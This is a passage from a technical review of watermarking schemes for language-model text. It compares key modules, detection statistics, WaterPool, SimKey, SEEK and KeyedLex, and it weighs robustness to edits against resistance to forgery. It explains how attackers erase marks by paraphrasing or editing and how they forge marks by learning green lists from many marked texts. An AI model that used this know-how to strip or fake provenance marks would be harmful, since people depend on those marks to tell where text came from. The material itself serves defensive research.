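Huang and Wan divide a text watermark into two modules. The key module picks a random number, the key, for each position during generation and tries to recover it at detection. The mark module uses the key to choose a token during generation and to score that token at detection. The key is the only connection between the modules, so a designer can combine any key module with any mark module. The green list, Gumbel sampling and inverse-transform sampling are mark modules. Existing schemes pair them with one of three key modules.

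| Key module | Writing | Detection | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Takes keys from a stored pool | Tries every candidate and keeps the best match | The schemes of Kuditipudi and colleagues |
| Context hash | Hashes the preceding tokens | Repeats the hash | The original green list |
| Fixed key | Uses one key everywhere | Uses the same key | Unigram |

Search finds the right key reliably, but it takes time, and the best of many scores is fairly high even for unmarked text. A context hash takes one step per token, but an edit to any hashed token gives the detector a wrong key. In Huang and Wan's tests, random edits to 10% of the tokens cut the detection rate of Gamma, a scheme with a five-token context, from 96.9% to 17.9%. A fixed key can't be restored wrongly, but it makes the embedder favour the same words in every text.

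### A fresh key for every answer

Under Huang and Wan's strict definition, a watermark is imperceptible if any set of answers has the same joint probability, averaged over keys, as under the unmarked model. They prove that a watermark meets this definition if each answer's keys are independent of every other answer's and the mark module is unbiased, meaning that it gives each token its original probability when averaged over keys.

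In the proof, independence makes the average probability of a set of answers equal to the product of the averages for each token. Unbiasedness makes each of those averages equal to the model's own probability. With fresh keys, Gumbel sampling therefore repeats an answer no more often than the unmarked model does. The green list is biased, so no choice of keys can make it imperceptible in this sense.

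The conflict follows from the independence condition. A provider that draws a fresh key for each of N answers must test a suspect text against up to N keys. A smaller key space shortens the search but forces the provider to reuse keys.

Kuditipudi and colleagues had described this problem in 2023 for their own scheme, which starts each answer at a random point in one key sequence. For T answers of up to m tokens to avoid overlapping, the sequence must be much longer than mT² numbers, because the number of pairs that could overlap grows with the square of T. For 1,000 answers of 200 tokens, that is more than 200 million numbers. Aligning one 200-token text with such a sequence, in blocks of 50 tokens, would take about 100 trillion steps.

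They also point out that the provider could record how much of the sequence it has used and start each answer where the last one ended. Then 200,000 numbers would be enough for the same 1,000 answers, and the search would shrink by a factor of 1,000. They rejected this option because they wanted a scheme that needs no record.

### Large key spaces that need no search

The two conditions are sufficient for imperceptibility, but Huang and Wan don't prove that they are necessary. Their conclusion about search also depends on the assumption that the detector has to find the right key by going through those the provider has used.

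A context hash already avoids this conflict. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of five tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible contexts, each with its own key. The detector restores the right key in one step because the context is in the text. A large key space therefore makes restoration hard only when the text doesn't identify the key. However, the hash still repeats a key whenever a context recurs.

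It isn't clear how much that repetition matters. Huang and Wan drew 20 answers to each prompt and measured the share of three-word sequences that were distinct. Gamma and Delta, two unbiased schemes with hashed keys, matched the unmarked model at 96.2%.

In *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) drew 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the average perplexity of marked and unmarked answers to the same prompt. The gap was only 0.30 between two runs of the unmarked model, but 1.78 for inverse-transform sampling and 1.89 for Gumbel sampling. This is hard to reconcile with the result for Delta, which also uses inverse-transform sampling. The two teams may have handled the opening words differently. If the embedder leaves the first few tokens unmarked, answers to the same prompt soon have different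 contexts.

Conversely, Wu and colleagues prove that if keys sometimes repeat, a mark module that preserves each token's probability on average can preserve the joint distribution of several answers only if it never changes the probabilities under any key. Such a module adds no watermark. So schemes of this type need fresh keys to be exactly imperceptible over any number of answers.

A designer with a limited supply of keys can still reduce the bias. The beta-watermark, proposed in the same paper, arranges the vocabulary in a keyed order and moves probability from the first half of the distribution to the second. A parameter β sets how much of that probability stays in the first half, from none at β = 0 to all of it at β = 0.5. Raising β from 0 to 0.3 reduced the perplexity gap from 0.38 to 0.31, close to the unmarked 0.30, but cut detection at a 1% false positive rate from 94.7% to 40.7%.

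Cryptographers avoid the search by relaxing the definition. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) requires only that no feasible computation can tell marked answers from unmarked ones, however many answers an observer collects. One decoding key then works for all the answers. Each answer carries a fresh string of bits that looks random, which Li and colleagues describe as spread across the whole output.

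The strings satisfy hidden rules. For example, bits 3, 17 and 40 might add up to an even number more often than chance. The decoding key is the list of rules, and the detector counts how many of them the text satisfies. A damaged bit affects only the rules that include it, so the watermark survives cropping and the random replacement or deletion of a constant fraction of the text. The embedder uses new randomness for every answer, but the detector does not need to recover it.

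This is a counterexample to the claim that many indistinguishable answers require a search over many keys. However, its security depends on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard, such as finding a hidden pattern in noisy sums of bits. Its tolerance also covers random errors, whereas someone trying to remove the mark can choose which words to change. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) sets a stronger requirement, that the mark survive a small number of edits even by someone who knows the secret key. These guarantees apply as texts grow long, so they don't establish how well the methods would work on a 200-token answer.

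### Computation and evidence

Searching over keys, like searching over alignments in audio, increases both the computing time and the amount of data the detector needs. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of keys, but the amount of text needed grows only with the logarithm of that number.

If an operator allows a false positive rate of 1% for the whole search, the threshold with one key is z = 2.33. With a million independent keys, each test can have a false positive rate of only one in 100 million, which raises the threshold to 5.61. Since z grows with the square root of text length, reaching the higher threshold takes (5.61/2.33)², or about 5.8, times as much text. The table gives the required lengths for a green list with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, on choices like the one in the weather sentence.

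| Keys tried | Threshold z | Tokens to reach it on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 67 |
| 1 million | 5.6 | 116 |
| 1 billion | 6.7 | 166 |

The growth is logarithmic because the chance that unmarked text scores above z shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2). Each thousandfold increase in the number of keys therefore adds about the same amount to z², which here requires about 50 more tokens. At these lengths, the detector catches only about half of the marked texts. Catching about 98% requires an average score 2 above the threshold, and a million keys then need about three times as much text as one key.

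Computing time is the larger obstacle for a big provider. If each of 2 billion answers had its own key, a detector would need only about 170 tokens of such text, which is shorter than many ordinary answers. But scoring one 200-token text with every key would take 400 billion lookups. Kuditipudi and colleagues also suggest that computation may limit their scheme more than statistical power does.

Wu and colleagues conclude that giving each answer its own secret key is impractical. They prove that if each of M keys has a false positive rate of p, searching all of them has a false positive rate of 1 − (1 − p)^M, which approaches 1 as M grows. However, their formula assumes a fixed threshold, and an operator can raise the threshold with the modest drawback shown in the table.

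*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* applies the same formula to the p-value when every user has a separate key. Its tests simulated 1,000 users with 100 watermarked texts each, averaging 149 tokens, and added users with no texts. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 for the whole search, the green-list detector identified the right user for 77% of texts among 100 users, 73% among 1,000 and 68% among 10,000, a drop of four or five percentage points for each tenfold rise in users.

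The same work reduces computing time by making each user's list of random numbers a rotated copy of one shared list. The detector generates the shared list once per token and rotates it for each user, but it still has to add up a score for every user.

*Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) finds that false positives grow "uncontrollably" when there are many users or the text is short. The analysis holds the miss rate fixed, so the operator can't compensate by raising the threshold. The paper proposes adding a separate mark used only for detection, so that detecting a watermark no longer depends on the search for the text's user.

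A detector that knows the right key in advance avoids both problems. *MarkTune* (2025) places the watermark in a model's weights. When text from a marked copy of Qwen3-4B was tested with ten randomly chosen wrong keys, the detector flagged it at about the intended 1% rate for each key. Someone who tried all ten keys on unmarked text would raise a false alarm about 10% of the time. But a provider that already knows which copy it is checking runs only one test, so the number of other copies doesn't affect its false-alarm rate.

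### Looking up the key

WaterPool gives every answer a fresh key and tries to recover that key at detection without testing the others. The provider computes an embedding of each finished answer, a list of 128 numbers that represents the answer's meaning, and stores it with the key. To check a suspect text, the provider computes its embedding, finds the closest stored one, and tests the text with only that embedding's key. An edited or translated answer should still be closer in meaning to its original than to any other stored answer.

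The lookup compares texts with texts and doesn't score any keys, so it avoids nearly all of the loss of evidence that comes from scoring many keys. Huang and Wan also state that every stored key is independent of every unmarked text. That is true of a key picked in advance, but not quite true of one picked by the lookup. The lookup picks a stored answer because it resembles the suspect text, and the key for that answer favoured the words the answer contains. If someone happened to write nearly the same sentences, their text would therefore match the key better than chance.

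In practice, the effect seems small. To test for false alarms, Huang and Wan used 1.8 million answers that six other models gave to the same prompts. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of these answers, the detection rates for watermarked text were almost the same as when they set it using unmarked text from the original model. A much stricter false positive rate, such as one in a million, would be a harder test.

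An older method, by Krishna and colleagues, also stores every answer, but it flags a suspect text if it is similar to one of them. This is less reliable when other models answer the same question, because their answers are similar too. Huang and Wan tested that case with lightly edited text and measured a detection rate more than 40 percentage points below those of most other watermarks. WaterPool uses similarity only to choose a key, then uses a statistical test to decide whether the text is watermarked.

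The WaterPool experiments used OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, with 20 answers of 50 to 70 tokens to each prompt. About 3,000 prompts came from web text, and a similar number were questions that call for long explanations. The table gives the detection rates for OPT-1.3B on web text at a false positive rate of 1%. The model DIPPER produced the paraphrases, and the translations go into Russian and back.

| Scheme | Unedited | 10% of tokens edited | Paraphrased | Translated |
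|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 98.4% | 88.9% | 15.1% | 29.5% |
| Green list with WaterPool | 98.3% | 95.3% | 24.6% | 42.3% |
| Gumbel sampling | 97.2% | 93.5% | 18.3% | 31.1% |
| Gumbel sampling with WaterPool | 98.4% | 96.7% | 26.2% | 51.4% |
| Inverse-transform sampling | 73.4% | 26.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Inverse-transform sampling with WaterPool | 92.6% | 68.5% | 4.1% | 10.8% |

WaterPool improves detection in nearly every case, and most when the text has changed. But about half or more of the translated texts still escape detection, as do about three-quarters of the paraphrased ones. Restoring the right key can't bring back words that the paraphrase replaced. For questions, the detection rate after translation rose from 55.0% to 72.6% for Gumbel sampling, but only from 46.6% to 50.1% for the green list.

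Part of the gain for Gumbel sampling comes from WaterPool removing a search. The ordinary version used a sequence of 80 numbers, so its detector had to consider 80 starting points. If these behave like independent keys, searching them takes about 2.5 times as much text as a single test. Having only 80 starting points also made answers repeat, and WaterPool restores their variety. Among 20 answers to a prompt, 82.2% of three-word sequences were distinct with the ordinary version and 96.2% with WaterPool, the same as for the unmarked model.

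The comparison for the green list is less clean, because the lookup can't explain all of the improvement from 29.5% to 42.3%. WaterPool uses a single key for each answer, so the green list stays the same throughout the answer. This is Unigram with a new list for every answer, and a fixed list resists edits even without a lookup. Unigram was detectable in 35.4% of translated texts, though the rate varied by about nine points between runs. Huang and Wan also generated each answer with three different keys and kept the one with the strongest watermark, because some lists worked much better than others.

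WaterPool also doesn't reduce the green list's damage to the text. On web text, perplexity was 7.8 for the unmarked model, 9.6 for the ordinary green list and 9.9 with WaterPool. The mark module raises the odds of green words whatever key it receives, so a better key module can't remove that distortion.

### What the stored record costs

WaterPool again requires a stored record, as the image detector of Cox and colleagues did. The provider has to keep a small entry for every answer, with 256 bytes for the embedding and 4 for the key. The key is this small because a generator can produce all of an answer's random numbers from one seed.

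For 2 billion answers a month, that comes to 520 GB. Huang and Wan based the 2 billion on ChatGPT's monthly visits, but one visit can produce many answers. Ten times as many answers would take 5.2 TB a month, which a large company could still store easily. Searching 100 million records took less than a millisecond per text on ten graphics cards.

They also tested whether a larger database leads to more wrong lookups by adding up to 102 million fragments of web text. For Gumbel sampling, detection after translation fell only from 51.2% to 50.3%. But at 2 billion answers a month, 102 million is about a day and a half of output. Each of the last few doublings of the database lowered detection by about 0.13 percentage points, so a year of answers might lower it by roughly one more point if that rate held. Random web fragments are also fairly easy to tell apart from an answer, whereas a real database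 would contain thousands of similar answers to popular questions. The test database included 20 answers to each prompt, so the test covered this problem only on a small scale.

Keeping a record has drawbacks besides storage. Only someone with access to the database can check a text, whereas a green-list detector needs just the master key. A company that releases its model's weights can't record what other people generate with them. The provider also holds a summary of the meaning of every answer, including answers that users would prefer it not to keep. A document that combines paragraphs from several answers has no single original, and the published tests don't cover this case because they edit one complete answer at a time.

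Key secrecy is the least certain part of the comparison. Huang and Wan note that Unigram's repeated words may make it easier to attack, but they did not try to learn WaterPool's keys. In theory, WaterPool should do well because it uses an independent key for each answer, which means earlier answers reveal nothing about the next key.

In the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues, a longer key sequence forces an attacker to collect more answers before learning about the key, but it also makes detection slower. The time the provider can spend on detection therefore limits how many answers an attacker needs. WaterPool loosens that limit because looking up a key in a database takes far less time than scoring every key. The provider must keep the database secret, however, because anyone who copied it would have the keys to every recorded answer.

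### Computing the key from the meaning

*SimKey* (Kodama, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) also uses meaning to restore keys, but without a record. Its embedder computes an embedding of the preceding text and compares it with four secret random directions. Each comparison gives one bit, depending on whether the embedding points towards that direction or away from it. A hash of the four bits and a secret number gives the key. Edits that change the words but keep the meaning often leave the bits, and therefore the key, unchanged.

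To avoid repeating a key whenever the same meaning recurs, the embedder picks one of four versions of this procedure at random for each token. The detector has no record of these choices, so it tries all four versions and keeps the best score for each token.

On undamaged text, the method worked about as well as ordinary hashing. After translation into French and back, it raised detection at a 1% false positive rate from 11% to 50% for Gumbel sampling, from 63% to 69% for SynthID-Text and from 1% to 30% for WaterMax. These figures come from 80 marked texts, so the change for SynthID-Text amounts to five texts and could be chance. The 120 unmarked texts are also few for setting a 1% threshold.

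A detector needs much more text if it searches for the key at every token than if it searches once for the whole text. With one known key, the score that Kodama and colleagues use for Gumbel sampling shifts by an average of 0.64 standard deviations per token on choices like the one in the weather sentence. Taking the best of four keys at each token halves this shift to 0.32, so detection needs about four times as much text. If the embedder picked one of the four keys for the entire text, the detector would need only about 46% more text than with one known key.

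The problem is even worse for green lists. An unmarked token is on at least one of four green lists 68% of the time with γ = 0.25 and 94% with γ = 0.5. Kodama and colleagues therefore advise using only one version of the procedure with green lists.

SimKey also has the conflict that Huang and Wan described. Four bits have 16 combinations, so the four versions give at most 64 possible keys for all the text a model ever writes. Adding bits allows more keys, but the detector then restores the right key less often. If an edit turns the embedding by 20 degrees, all the bits stay the same with probability (1 − 20/180)^b, where b is the number of bits.

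| Bits | Possible keys | Chance that the key survives the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 62% |
| 8 | 1,024 | 39% |
| 16 | 262,144 | 15% |

Kodama and colleagues found that their method barely changes perplexity. But perplexity is computed on one answer at a time, so it wouldn't show whether answers repeat one another because they share the same 64 keys, or how quickly an attacker could learn those keys.

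## Context windows: erasure against forgery

A detector that hashes the preceding tokens needs neither a search over keys nor a stored record, but its designer has to choose how many tokens to hash. Widening this context window of h tokens makes it easier to alter marked text until the detector no longer finds the mark (erasure), and harder to make text that the model never wrote pass as marked (forgery).

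### How far an edit reaches

After an edit, a position still counts as evidence only if its own token and the h tokens before it are all unchanged. Suppose an editor replaces a share e of the tokens, chosen at random. Each token survives with probability 1 − e, so all h + 1 survive with probability

(1 − e)^(h+1)

The surplus of green tokens shrinks to the fraction of positions where the token is original and the detector reconstructs the correct green list. At all other positions, tokens are green only at the chance rate. The z-score shrinks by the same factor because the number of scored tokens stays the same.

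Take the 200-token passage with 90 green tokens and γ = 0.25, which scored 6.53 before any editing.

| Window h | z after 10% replaced | z after 25% replaced | Possible contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 billion |
| 4 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 6 × 10¹⁸ |

With a four-token window, replacing a tenth of the tokens lowers the passage's score to just below the usual threshold of 4. Restoring the original score would take about 2.9 times as much text, compared with 1.2 times for a fixed list.

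Adjacent edits do less damage than scattered ones. If the 20 replaced tokens are adjacent, they spoil 24 positions at h = 4 and z falls only to 5.7, compared with about 82 spoiled positions if they are scattered at random.

The formula gives the loss of evidence, but the loss of detection also depends on how much evidence a scheme had beyond what detection requires. WeaveMark and BiMark both derive their keys from preceding tokens. When Park and colleagues replaced 10% of the tokens, the share of 16-bit messages recovered fell from 96.6% to 86.0% for WeaveMark, but from 83.0% to 30.7% for BiMark.

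The formula also comes close to the drop from 80% to 17% that Rijo reports for OpenAI's detector after a quarter of the words change. It gives about 16% for a window of two tokens, if scores follow a bell curve and the passages are equally long. The comparison is rough because textGrain doesn't use green lists and some words consist of several tokens.

### What a forger can learn

A forger has to find out which words the key favours in each context. Shen, Huang and Wan (2025) explain in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the vocabulary size raised to the power h. With a wide window, a forger sees most contexts too rarely to learn anything from them.

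A narrow window gives less protection than the number of possible contexts suggests, because some contexts recur constantly. If "the" makes up 5% of a model's tokens, the model uses the list for "the" 50,000 times in a million tokens. A forger needs to learn only the lists that ordinary sentences use most.

Carmona and colleagues tested this with the green-list scheme on OPT-1.3B, using a forger that studied 200 marked texts. At h = 1, the detector accepted 81% of the forgeries, even though the forger had seen fewer tokens than there are lists, assuming about 200 tokens per text. At h = 4, the detector accepted 5%, the same as its false positive rate.

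Repetition also helps the forger more than the detector. A careful detector counts each combination of context and token only once, but a forger can average over every repetition, just as an attacker can average many images that share a carrier.

Even so, a four-token window doesn't rule out forgery. Shen and colleagues tested a green-list variant that hashes the sum of four token numbers, against an attacker who had collected 30,000 watermarked answers of up to 800 tokens. The detector accepted between 17% and 26% of the forgeries, depending on the prompts, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Carmona and colleagues gave their strongest forgers at most 12,000 texts and didn't test those forgers against the green list with h = 4.

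### Several tokens for one key

Shen and colleagues start from a variant of the green list in which a hash gives each token in the window a number, and the smallest number alone selects the list. An edit changes the list only if it removes the token with the smallest number or adds one with a smaller number. With a six-token window and 10% of tokens replaced at random, the list stays the same at about 84% of positions, compared with 53% when all six tokens are hashed together.

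The list is even harder to change if several tokens share the smallest number, because an editor then has to change all of them. Shen and colleagues made such ties common by reducing the hash to 16 possible values. With an eight-token window and a false positive rate of 1%, their detector caught 78.9% of ChatGPT's paraphrases of watermarked news texts, up from 49.5% with the full range of values. Forgery became no easier. But 16 values allow only 16 green lists, and the text became less varied.

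Their scheme, SEEK, keeps the ties and increases the number of lists. It divides the vocabulary into six parts and gives each token in a six-token window a number from 1 to 6. Each part has two possible colourings, one for when its number appears in the window and one for when it doesn't. Suppose the numbers in the window are 3, 5, 3, 1, 6 and 3. Part 3 uses its "present" colouring, and will keep it unless an editor changes all three of the different tokens numbered 3. Parts 2 and 4 use their "absent" colouring. Six parts with two colourings each allow up to 64 green lists.

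When 10% of tokens change at random, a token's part keeps its colouring about 94% of the time, so the 200-token passage's score would fall from 6.53 to about 5.5. The score would fall to 3.1 with a single hash of six tokens and to 5.9 with a fixed list.

The table compares SEEK with the smallest-number rule. The detection results are for paraphrased news texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and the DIPPER column uses the harsher of two settings. The forgery results are for the attacker with 30,000 marked answers, tested on one set of prompts at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

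| Scheme | Detected after ChatGPT | Detected after DIPPER | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest number, h = 3 | 83.3% | 28.7% | 98% |
| Smallest number, h = 4 | 73.5% | 25.4% | 85% |
| Smallest number, h = 6 | 52.9% | 14.4% | 13% |
| SEEK, h = 6 | 80.5% | 36.8% | 10% |

SEEK cuts successful forgeries by 88% in the paper's main comparison, which is with the older rule at h = 4. Most of that reduction comes from the wider window, since the older rule also resists forgery well at h = 6. SEEK's own contribution is to recover the robustness that the wider window loses. This gain in robustness holds on other models. After ChatGPT paraphrased texts from Mistral-7B, SEEK's detector caught 90.2% of them, compared with 47.1% for the older rule at h = 6.

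SEEK also resisted forgers who train a copy of the model on marked text. On the same prompts, the detector accepted 11% of their forgeries at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 24% for the smallest-number rule at h = 6.

These results may overstate SEEK's resistance to forgery. In SEEK's algorithm, the secret key determines the colourings but not the numbers assigned to tokens. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that an attacker knows those numbers, and so has only two colours per word to learn. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 100,000 unknowns, far fewer than the six-token window suggests. The statistical forger that Shen and colleagues tested probably made little use of this structure, because it estimates favoured words from the windows themselves and its success didn't depend on the number of hash values.

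### One list per sentence

Carmona and colleagues consider an attacker who reads a watermark's published design and then picks the attack the watermark resists least. Their own scheme, KeyedLex (November 2026), changes the green list once per sentence, based on the grammar of the previous sentence.

A program labels each word in a sentence with its class, such as noun or verb, and calculates the share of each of 13 classes. "The cat sat on the mat" is one-third nouns, one-third determiners, one-sixth verbs and one-sixth prepositions. "The dog lay on the rug" has the same profile, so the sentence after either one uses the same list. KeyedLex sorts profiles into four groups, each with its own list of green tokens covering half the vocabulary, and adds δ = 2 to the scores of the tokens on the list. The grouping is public, but the lists are secret.

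The detector tests every sentence against all four lists. For each list, it computes

λ = g·ln(p/γ) + (n − g)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − γ))

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence, g the number on the list, and p the share expected if the model wrote the sentence with that list. Suppose p = 0.75 and γ = 0.5. A 20-token sentence with 15 tokens on the right list scores 2.6 for that list, and about −2.9 for a list that contains 10 of its tokens. The detector combines the four results and gives more weight to the list that the previous sentence's grammar points to.

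If an edit has made that hint useless and all four lists get equal weight, the combined score is about 1.2. Searching over the lists can lower the score by at most ln 4, or about 1.4, per sentence. The green list with h = 1 can't use this method, because its detector would have to search at every word, and one green word adds only 0.4.

Carmona and colleagues attacked nine schemes on two models. "Forged" is the share of the best forger's texts that the detector accepted at a false positive rate of 5%. "Lost" is the share of the detector's advantage over guessing that the most damaging edit removed.

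| Scheme | Source of the key | Forged, OPT-1.3B | Lost, OPT-1.3B | Forged, Mistral-7B | Lost, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | Previous tokens | 6% | 66% | 9% | 68% |
| DiPmark | Previous tokens | 9% | 91% | 8% | 92% |
| Green list, h = 4 | Previous tokens | 5% | 93% | 7% | 80% |
| Green list, h = 1 | Previous token | 94% | 37% | 90% | 41% |
| SIR | Meaning of preceding text | 87% | 25% | 94% | 22% |
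| Unigram | Fixed list | 100% | 15% | 100% | 18% |
| SemStamp | Meaning of a sentence | 96% | 100% | 97% | not run |
| k-SemStamp | Meaning of a sentence | 97% | 100% | 99% | not run |
| KeyedLex | Grammar of a sentence | 33% | 53% | 56% | 60% |

Schemes that hash several previous tokens are hard to forge but easy to erase, while those with a stable key are easy to forge but hard to erase. Taking the key from the meaning of the text doesn't avoid this trade-off. SIR survives paraphrasing well, but its lists recur often enough for a forger to learn them.

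SemStamp and its variant fail against both forgery and erasure. They divide possible sentence meanings into a few regions, which are easy to learn, and removing the punctuation destroys the sentence boundaries that their detectors rely on.

KeyedLex falls between the extremes. Carmona and colleagues rank each scheme by the worse of its two figures. This puts KeyedLex ahead on both models, with 53% and 60% against 66% and 68% for SynthID-Text. But an accepted forgery and a lost signal do different kinds of harm. A university that uses a detector in disciplinary cases might well prefer SynthID-Text, because a forged mark could count as evidence against an innocent person.

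The remaining signal is also weak for both schemes. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random marked text above a random unmarked one, so guessing gives 50%. If the detectors were nearly perfect before the attack, KeyedLex's loss of 53% leaves an AUC of about 74%, and SynthID-Text's loss of 66% leaves about 67%.

KeyedLex has other weaknesses. Its detector finds only 87.5% of unedited 200-token texts from OPT-1.3B at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 98% for Unigram and 100% for SynthID-Text. The mark raises perplexity by 4.1, slightly less than the green list does. On Mistral-7B, a forger who trained a copy of the model on 10,000 marked texts succeeded 56% of the time. Carmona and colleagues tested only English text.

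KeyedLex loses about half its signal when punctuation is removed. When Carmona and colleagues ran the detector on blocks of 20 tokens instead of sentences, it kept 96% of its signal after that edit, but accepted 54% of forgeries instead of 30%. Adding lists didn't help much. The forgery acceptance rate stayed near 25% with four, eight or sixteen lists, while detection of the scheme's own text fell from 92% with four or eight to 85% with sixteen.

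Most of the method's robustness comes from testing every list rather than from grammar. After DIPPER paraphrased the texts, the detector kept 57% of its signal without the hint from the previous sentence and 62% with it. Grammar matters more when the mark is weak, or when an attacker rewords a sentence many times to average several lists together. In a test of that attack, the detector still caught 59% of texts with a grammar-based key, compared with 27% with a key based on the sentence's words.

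### Training a mark against both attacks

Someone can forge a marked text without learning the key by taking a genuinely marked answer and changing a few words so that it becomes false or offensive. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* that robust marks survive such edits, and that using several keys makes the keys harder to steal but the mark easier to remove.

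An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, try to make a mark that survives a paraphrase and disappears when the meaning changes. They train a model to produce a green list from a text. A language model then paraphrases the text while favouring the green tokens, so the method marks existing writing. The detector runs the trained model on a suspect text to rebuild the list, then measures how much of the text is green.

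Reinforcement learning then adjusts the trained model. The reward rises with the detection scores of the marked text and its paraphrase, and falls with the scores of versions in which an attacker has reversed the sentiment or inserted hate speech. It also falls when the score of any unmarked text, original or altered, departs from 0.5. Without the penalties on altered unmarked text, the model could increase its reward by recognising hate speech and paraphrases instead of the mark.

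The table gives AUCs for 200 news texts that Llama-3.1-8B watermarked. The last two columns should be low, because the watermark is supposed to disappear.

| Scheme | Unedited | Paraphrased | Sentiment reversed | Hate speech added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100.0% | 72.7% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| Unigram | 99.5% | 82.0% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Earlier trained model | 98.0% | 72.0% | 34.7% | 34.4% |
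| Reinforcement learning | 97.3% | 95.1% | 31.8% | 1.3% |

The new model started from the earlier trained model and was 23 points more robust to paraphrasing, with little loss on unedited text. Perplexity was similar for all four.

If an edit only erased the mark, the AUC would be about 50%. An AUC of 1.3% means nearly every marked text with added hate speech scored below ordinary unmarked text, so the detector seems to respond to the hate speech itself as well as to the mark. With Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was higher for paraphrased texts (98.3%) than for unedited ones (95.1%), which suggests that the detector also responds to the paraphraser's style. An and colleagues show that their penalties reduce this behaviour, but don't claim that the penalties remove it.

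The reward terms also conflict. Rewarding low scores for unmarked text, instead of scores near 0.5, raised the AUC after paraphrasing from 95.1% to 99.0%, but it also raised the AUC after sentiment reversal, which should be low, from 31.8% to 52.0%. The designers have to train a new list-making model for each language model, and the reward doesn't measure text quality.

"Security" has a narrower meaning here than in the work on images. These AUCs measure whether a mark disappears after a harmful edit, not how many marked texts an attacker would need to learn the lists, which was SIR's weakness in the tests by Carmona and colleagues.

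### Moving the boundary

Carmona and colleagues write that KeyedLex "does not escape this trade-off", and the same is true of SEEK. At a window of six tokens, SEEK is much harder to erase than the older rule and about as hard to forge. But Unigram, which has a single list, is still harder to erase. After the same ChatGPT paraphrases, its detector caught 91.8% of texts and SEEK's caught 80.5%.

The conflict probably affects any detector that has to recover a reused key from the text alone. To survive rewording, the key has to depend on something that rewording seldom changes, such as grammar, meaning or the presence of certain words. These features recur across many texts, so a forger can combine what the texts reveal about each list. A designer can make forgery harder, for example by changing the list only at sentence boundaries, or help the detector find the right list after an edit. The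 work on these designs does not prove that the conflict is unavoidable, but none of the tests shows a scheme that avoids it.

WaterPool avoids this conflict because it leaves a forger no reused list to learn, but it requires a stored record. With a fresh key, someone can still make a small harmful edit to a marked answer and keep the mark, because most of the original words remain.

The large providers appear to have accepted the risk of erasure. Anthropic expects some of Claude's watermark to survive light editing, but acknowledges that a rewrite replacing every word removes it. Carmona and colleagues tested SynthID-Text as Google released it, so their forgery rates of 6% and 9% don't necessarily apply to Claude's version or to OpenAI's textGrain.
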